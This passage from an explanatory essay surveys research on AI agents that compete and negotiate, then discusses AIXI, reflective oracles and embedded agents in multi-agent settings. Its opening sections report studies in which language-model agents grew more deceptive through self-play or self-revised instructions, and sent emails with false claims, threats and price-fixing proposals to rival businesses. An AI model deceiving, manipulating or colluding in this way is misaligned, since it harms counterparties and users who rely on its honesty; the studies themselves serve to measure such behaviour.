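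When both sides learned together through self-play, prices moved in the seller's favour rather than settling at an equal split, and more negotiations failed. In the worst case, the two sides together lost 14 per cent of the available gains. Each side was still rewarded for its own profit, but the learned behaviour and the outcome both became worse. This is a curriculum in Leibo and colleagues' sense, since each side had to adapt to the other, but what they learned made the pair less successful at trading.

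However, the trained agents' increased dishonesty may not be why they earned more money. In one comparison, training left the model's messages nearly as bland as before and mainly made its offers more aggressive. Among the untrained models, the side that knew both price limits made misleading claims but usually got less than half of the gain.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let agents learn without changing the models' weights. Two agents bid for a contract, and a client chose between them based only on what they said. After a session, an agent could reflect on it and rewrite its own instructions. All six models then won more often. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64 to 78 per cent, although nobody had told it that deception was allowed.

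Before any revision, each model had already said something false in at least 84 per cent of its sessions. The agents' goal was to win the contract throughout, so revision changed only the strategy written in their instructions and how often they won. Ying and colleagues call deception an *evolutionarily stable* strategy, meaning that once it is common, a rare alternative can't displace it. But each agent revised its instructions only once, which is too little to show stability. The results also don't clearly show that honest strategies lose. When the researchers asked agents to favour them, Gemini won every bid, but this is hard to interpret because the share of Gemini's turns containing deception fell while the number of deceptive claims per session rose.

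The third study involved no training. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The agents' instructions were to make a profit and did not mention honesty or deception. The researchers classified 12.6 per cent of the emails as misaligned, which covers false claims, manipulation, threats and proposals to fix prices. In one email, an agent invited a competitor to charge $3.00 for water to keep everyone's margins healthy.

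The odds that one of these emails was misaligned fell by about 10 per cent every 30 days, the opposite of what we would expect if exposure to competition gradually made agents less honest. If that rate held all year, the odds at the end would be about a quarter of those at the start. Agents with falling revenue were not detectably more dishonest, and more capable models were not especially likely to exploit weaker ones. But the odds of a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high when the same rival had recently sent one, and 1.58 times as high when the sender was short of stock.

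Some of this may be carelessness. About 65 per cent of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, and the main judge found no confirmed intent to deceive in the available reasoning behind them. The agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked in their bank records. In 73 per cent of these cases, they had looked at the records within the previous simulated day. The agents may still have intended to deceive, because the researchers saw only summaries of their reasoning. In 69 emails that had looked harmless, the summaries showed knowing misrepresentation.

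The agents in this study had a fixed objective and fixed weights, but their behaviour varied with their circumstances. The researchers compared only the profits of competing agents and agents that ran a business alone, so the study doesn't show how much of the dishonesty was due to competition.

### Can competition make AI systems more helpful?

Some theorists argue that competition can protect users from AI systems that don't share their goals. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) examines a user who can consult several AI providers, each with a different bias. Its central condition is that some weighted combination of the providers' objectives, with no negative weights, comes close to the user's own.

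Suppose a patient wants the most effective drug. Two providers care about effectiveness, but one also earns money when patients choose expensive drugs, and the other when they choose cheap ones. If the two biases are equally strong, the average of the providers' objectives is exactly what the patient wants. The paper argues that strategic competition between such providers can give the user the full benefit of one perfectly aligned model. Competition would improve the outcome for the user without changing any provider's objective.

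The condition fails if all the providers are biased in the same direction. If both earned more from expensive drugs, no weighted average would remove the bias. El and Zou's sellers are in this position, because any of them might win customers by exaggerating. The two results are therefore compatible, and which one applies depends on whether rivals' incentives bias them in the same direction.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the theory to users who want different things. If providers can adapt their models to each user, a similar condition still guarantees everyone the benefits of a fully aligned model. The guarantee no longer holds if every user must get the same model, and the paper gives an example of an equilibrium in which the models are of no real use to anyone.

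## Do other agents contradict the theory of a universally intelligent individual?

The AI agents that bargained, bid and traded in these studies had to deal with one another, but universal intelligence is a theory of one agent that pursues one reward in an environment. If the theory can't account for other agents, it is at best a theory of solitary intelligence. To find out whether it can, we need to know how AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, learns and plans.

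### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI chooses an action and then receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. This cycle repeats, and the record of all actions and percepts so far is the *history*, h. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a program could generate, including programs that use random numbers. Each environment ν starts with a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), as in the universal intelligence formula. AIXI then repeats three steps:

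1. *Predict.* For each action a, it averages the predictions of all the environments, using their current weights w(ν). The probability of a percept e is ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν) ν(e | h, a).
2. *Plan.* It takes the action with the highest value Q, where Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) [r + γ max Q(hae, a′)].
3. *Learn.* When the percept arrives, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that this environment gave to the percept, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

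In the planning formula, r is the reward in percept e, and a′ is the next action. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula is recursive because the value of an action depends on the value of the best next action. AIXI therefore has to consider every possible future.

Suppose AIXI is playing *matching pennies*. Each of two players shows one side of a coin, and AIXI wins if the sides match. To keep the example small, suppose it considers only three kinds of opponent:

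| What AIXI has seen | Weight of "always heads" | Weight of "alternates, heads first" | Weight of "tosses a fair coin" | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 7/8 |
| Heads | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 9/14 |
| Heads, tails | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 9/10 |

AIXI shows heads each time. It wins the first round, loses the second, and is then 90 per cent sure of winning the third.

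Planning matters more when the opponent reacts. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from Ao and Wu's model, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose AIXI has learned that its partner will cooperate until betrayed and then defect forever. Cooperating is then worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + ... = 3/(1 − γ), while defecting is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, discounted in the same way. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 30 and 14, so AIXI cooperates. It would defect if γ were below 0.5.

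AIXI's beliefs and actions change with experience, but its objective does not. AIXI receives its reward as part of the percept and does not evaluate whether that reward is worth having.

### Other agents as part of the environment

The usual argument that other agents pose no problem is that they are part of the environment. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) makes this exact by combining the rules of a game with the other players' policies and averaging over whatever the agent can't see. The result is the agent's *subjective environment*, which is an ordinary environment in the theory's sense. If programs can generate the rules and the other policies, a program can generate the subjective environment too, so AIXI already gives it some weight.

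The other agents may also be learning, which violates the assumption in many standard reinforcement learning methods that the environment follows fixed rules. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that AIXI's way of predicting doesn't need this assumption. An opponent that learns still follows some program, and AIXI can discover how it learns. AIXI's predictions about the results of its own behaviour converge to the truth, and a known bound on its total prediction error is proportional to K, the complexity of the true environment. AIXI might therefore make about ten times as many mistakes with a rival whose behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe as with one whose behaviour takes 100.

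So an agent that does well in *all* environments does well among other agents. But a high score for universal intelligence doesn't guarantee this, because the score is a weighted average. An environment with a 1,000-bit description has a weight of only 2^(−1000), so an agent could fail completely in it and still have a nearly perfect score. The argument works better for AIXI, which learns about each environment it meets, than for high-scoring agents in general.

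### Can one AIXI predict another?

AIXI's predictions are sure to converge only if it gave the true environment some weight at the start. When an agent's beliefs about others meet this condition, they contain a *grain of truth*. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who, like AIXI, start with probabilities and update them on the evidence. They showed that if such players know the rules of an endlessly repeated game, and each gives some probability to the policies the others really follow, they end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium.

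It is hard to find a class of policies that also contains the best responses to those policies. Leike and colleagues give a small example from the prisoner's dilemma. Each policy in the class cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, then always defects. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to these policies, the best response is also in the class, so two such players can learn to predict each other. But if we add "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, the best response may no longer be in the class.

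AIXI has the same problem on a larger scale. It considers only worlds that a program can simulate, and no program can do what AIXI does, so it gives no weight to a world that contains a second AIXI. It might still predict the other AIXI well for a while, but nothing guarantees this.

Adding the missing policy doesn't help. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, if the second player starts to consider the first player's policy, its beliefs change, and so may its best policy. The first player may never have considered this new policy. If we add that one as well, the first player's best policy may change, and so on without end.

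This refutes the claim that AIXI can learn to predict every possible agent. It doesn't affect AIXI's ability to predict an ordinary AI program, since AIXI considers all programs. Two AIXIs could never meet in practice, but the problem still matters for real agents. Two good approximations of AIXI would each face an opponent about as complex as itself, and neither could fully simulate the other.

### An oracle that may toss a coin

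Leike and colleagues solved the problem with *reflective oracles*, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", even if the program consults the same oracle.

A program could seem to create a paradox by querying the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then doing the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so either answer is wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this because it may answer at random when the true probability of a 1 exactly equals the threshold in the query, which here is 1/2. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs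 1 half the time, so the true probability is 1/2 and the random answer is allowed.

Leike and colleagues let every agent and every environment use the same reflective oracle. They proved that the resulting class contains all computable policies and also the best policies of agents that consider the whole class. Each agent can therefore give some weight to a world that contains others as powerful as itself.

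The oracle is not computable, but some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the oracle's answers, although we can never tell how close the latest guess is. AIXI is not even limit-computable, so the solution is still impractical but closer to what real computers can do than the original theory.

The 2016 paper stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied to agents with reflective oracles. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say that the earlier paper did not fully formulate or prove this. They supply the missing step by constructing a single policy in the class that stands in for a player's uncertainty about all the others. Players who start with this policy as their model of each opponent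 eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game whose rules they know.

In matching pennies, this means that players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time. This is surprising because an agent that maximises expected reward never needs to choose randomly. But when the agent expects exactly the same reward from heads and tails, choosing randomly doesn't reduce its expected reward, and the oracle makes the choice random.

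Earlier impossibility theorems suggested that no rich class of policies could work. In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that adding small random amounts to the payoffs means exact ties between options almost never occur. Players then stop randomising, and either fail to predict each other or miss a chance to exploit an opponent. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two options equal. This answers the theorem, but the solution is idealised because real players can't count on perfect ties.

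Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players share one oracle. They speculate that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for subagents within one mind. If so, the idea that individuals can fully predict each other would be most plausible when they already have something in common. But a shared oracle makes beliefs consistent without storing knowledge about medicine or hunting, so it gives little support to the claim that intelligence belongs to society.

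### When nobody knows the rules

Even with a grain of truth, agents that don't know which game they are playing may never learn to play it well. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with another game of matching pennies, in which the first player wins when the coins match and the second wins when they differ. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins the rest, though either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern.

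They carry on because each has a *dogmatic* belief that any change will lead to a reward of 0 forever. Suppose the first player thinks a change would lead either to this outcome or to a win in every round. Changing looks worse than carrying on if the probability of the bad outcome is more than 1/3. For the second player, who is doing less well, that probability has to be more than 2/3. Since neither ever tries anything else, neither finds out that the belief is false.

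Leike and colleagues' remedy is *Thompson sampling*. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were in that environment, then picks again. This makes it explore more than AIXI does. If all the agents do this, the probability that each is within any given small margin of its best response approaches 1, even if they start unaware that other agents exist.

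But Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that two such agents could settle into permanent defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because that is also an equilibrium. With the payoffs above, each would earn 1 per round instead of the 3 they would earn by cooperating. So a group can do badly even if every individual learns to respond almost perfectly to the others.

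### Agents that are part of the world they predict

AIXI also treats its own policy as something outside the world. This can lead to bad choices when other agents resemble it. In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects. On the standard view in game theory, both should therefore defect, and each earns 1. But if the copy is sure to make the same choice, either both cooperate and earn 3 each, or both defect and earn 1 each.

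Meulemans and colleagues describe *embedded* agents that take this into account. An embedded agent considers whole *universes*, which include the agent and its surroundings, and it predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. Its choice can therefore be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose it thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability q. Cooperating is worth 3q, and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. It cooperates if q is more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

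This way of choosing, called *evidential decision theory*, is controversial. The more orthodox view, *causal decision theory*, counts only an action's effects, and one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential version partly because it allows cooperation and partly because it suits current AI models, which predict what usually follows an action. Neither reason shows that the agent ought to treat its choice as evidence.

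Meulemans and colleagues have a stronger case for expecting similar agents to exist. If two unrelated agents each take 1,000 bits to describe, a universe containing both needs about 2,000. If the agents are identical, we can describe one and add a short instruction to use it twice. A preference for simple universes therefore gives the identical pair roughly 2^1000 times as much weight as it would if each agent had to be described separately. Meulemans and colleagues proved that beliefs based on simplicity always link an agent to its environment in this way, with no upper limit on how strong the link can be. They suggest that this might help many AI agents built on the same model coordinate with little communication.

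The twin case limits the scope of the universal intelligence formula. The formula compares two policies by changing the agent's policy while holding the environment fixed, but a twin's policy changes whenever the agent's does. We could include an environment that mirrors the agent's move, but then the other player would be reacting to the move instead of making its own decision.

An embedded agent must also be able to predict itself, so the grain of truth problem returns. Meulemans and colleagues solve it in two ways. They extend reflective oracles to whole universes, and they introduce the *reflective universal inductor*, which makes consistent predictions about universes whose inhabitants rely on that same inductor. Unlike reflective oracles, the inductor requires all agents to start with the same beliefs and limits how many steps ahead they can plan.

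The agent in this theory is still an individual with its own reward. Hutter worked on the theory, and so did Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, who argue elsewhere that intelligence is collective. They seem to see no contradiction between the theory and that view.

### Losing to an opponent that thinks further ahead

Unlike real agents, AIXI has unlimited computing power. Potapov and colleagues imagine two agents of the type AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time, playing repeated rock-paper-scissors. They write that the agent with more computing resources "will definitely be winning", whereas a very simple agent could draw on average by playing at random. In their view, AIXI fails to model the importance of randomness, but they offer no proof or experiment.

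They are right about random play, which averages 0 against any opponent if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. More computing power doesn't help the opponent, because there is no pattern to find.

The stronger agent would be less certain to win. It could win every round if it could run the weaker agent's program before each move. But it would first have to work out what that program was, and the program would have to be predictable. A small advantage in computing power might not be enough.

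AIXI has a good reason not to randomise if its beliefs are right. Suppose it expects its opponent to play rock 40 per cent of the time, and paper and scissors 30 per cent each. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, playing paper is worth 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 on average, rock 0 and scissors −0.1. Choosing at random is worth 0, so paper is better. A stronger opponent that foresees this will play scissors, and the weaker agent will lose because its beliefs are wrong and it lacks the computing power to correct them. If each player could predict the other perfectly, they could reach a stable result only by making all three options equally good, and random play would then do as well as any other choice. Wyeth and colleagues' players do something like this in matching pennies, so a version of the theory for ideal agents can include randomness.

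Random play is also safe but not intelligent. Against someone who chooses rock 60 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 20 per cent each, always playing paper earns an average of 0.4 per round, while random play still earns 0. A sensible agent with limited computing power might look for patterns and switch to random play if it kept losing more often than chance would explain. This agent would score higher on universal intelligence than one that always plays at random, at least in environments like these two.

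So the example doesn't contradict the measure, but it does show that an agent facing cleverer opponents needs more than a scaled-down copy of AIXI. Potapov and colleagues add that an environment with many agents has far more computing power than any one of them, and that even a basic theory should take this into account. This criticism is fair, because the theory defines the best choice for an agent with unlimited time to think, which can be a poor guide for an agent whose time is limited.

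Meulemans and colleagues describe how, in practice, a neural network trained on interactions between agents can predict what another agent will do without simulating that agent's thoughts about the network's own reasoning. If the prediction is poor, the network can improve it by reasoning explicitly through a few levels of "she thinks that I think". This adds no information, but the extra computation can bring the prediction closer to that of an ideal predictor.

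### Can one agent learn to survive?

Potapov and colleagues' second objection is that only the evolution of many agents could optimise a fixed reward for staying alive, because no agent has experienced its own death.

When the agent eats a food and survives, it learns that the food is safe, at least in that amount. But it can't learn from its own experience whether a food it has never tried is deadly. Suppose either the red berries or the blue ones are deadly, and both possibilities are equally simple to describe. A solitary agent that has to eat one kind has a 50 per cent chance of dying, however intelligent it is. Among 1,000 agents that choose at random, about 500 survive, and if their offspring inherit their tastes, the next generation will avoid the deadly berries.

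An agent could also learn to avoid the red berries by seeing another animal eat them and die. To learn from this, it must expect that what happens to other bodies could happen to its own. A preference for simple explanations encourages that expectation, since one rule for all bodies is easier to describe than a rule with an exception for the observer. So Potapov and colleagues are right that the agent can't safely learn this from its own experience alone, but watching one other animal may be enough, without many generations of evolution.

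Work on unknown environments supports the narrower point. Leike and colleagues note that an agent may not learn to act well where one wrong action can cause a permanent loss. Thompson sampling doesn't remove this danger, because its guarantee compares the agent with the best policy available *from its present situation*. Once an agent is dead, even the best policy earns 0, so a dead agent counts as performing optimally.

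Pain and pleasure give earlier warnings, but an agent that minimises pain and maximises pleasure doesn't really have the goal of survival. It might refuse a painful operation that would save its life. Potapov and colleagues think it is very hard to specify good values before an agent is intelligent, so they think a general AI should either start with many built-in biases or learn better values during its life. They cite Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value* as an early study of the second option.

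In proposals of this kind, the agent is unsure which values are right and updates its opinion as it learns. Suppose a household robot is 80 per cent sure that its owner mainly wants clean floors and 20 per cent sure that she mainly wants quiet. Vacuuming is worth 10 in the first case and −20 in the second, so its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and the robot vacuums. When the owner shuts her door against the noise, the robot's confidence that she wants clean floors falls to 50 per cent. The expected value of vacuuming is now 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the robot stops.

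The robot still uses the same rule to turn evidence into values, even though it appears to have a new goal. Because this rule gives a definite value for any history, we can describe the robot as having one fixed objective that depends on its history. The universal intelligence formula already allows rewards of that kind. AIXI would need a small change, because it receives its rewards from the environment, whereas the robot works out its own values.

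Learned goals are therefore compatible with the theory, but someone still has to supply the rule for learning them. The robot can treat a shut door as evidence that the owner wants quiet only if it already has some idea of how people express their wishes. The theory doesn't determine which rule is good. Hutter also expects competition to replace agents with others that have different goals. The theory doesn't cover this either, because the population changes while each agent's objective stays fixed.

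### Which problems come from other agents?

Some of these problems would also affect an agent alone in the world, so they can't show that the theory fails because of other agents.

| Problem | Would a solitary agent have it? | Effect on the theory |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI gives no weight to worlds with other AIXIs | No | Refutes the claim that AIXI can learn to predict every agent |
| Dogmatic beliefs or a fatal mistake can stop an agent from learning | Yes | Refutes the claim that AIXI eventually does well in every environment |
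| A twin's policy changes with the agent's own | No | Limits its scope |
| An opponent with more computing power can exploit an agent | Only the lack of computing power, not the exploitation | Limits its scope |
| The reward, or the rule for learning values, comes from outside the theory | Yes | Limits its scope |
| No program can run AIXI or a reflective oracle exactly | Yes | Makes it impractical |

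The only refutation that depends on other agents is that AIXI can't predict agents as powerful as itself. Agents that share a reflective oracle don't have this problem, and each is still an individual.
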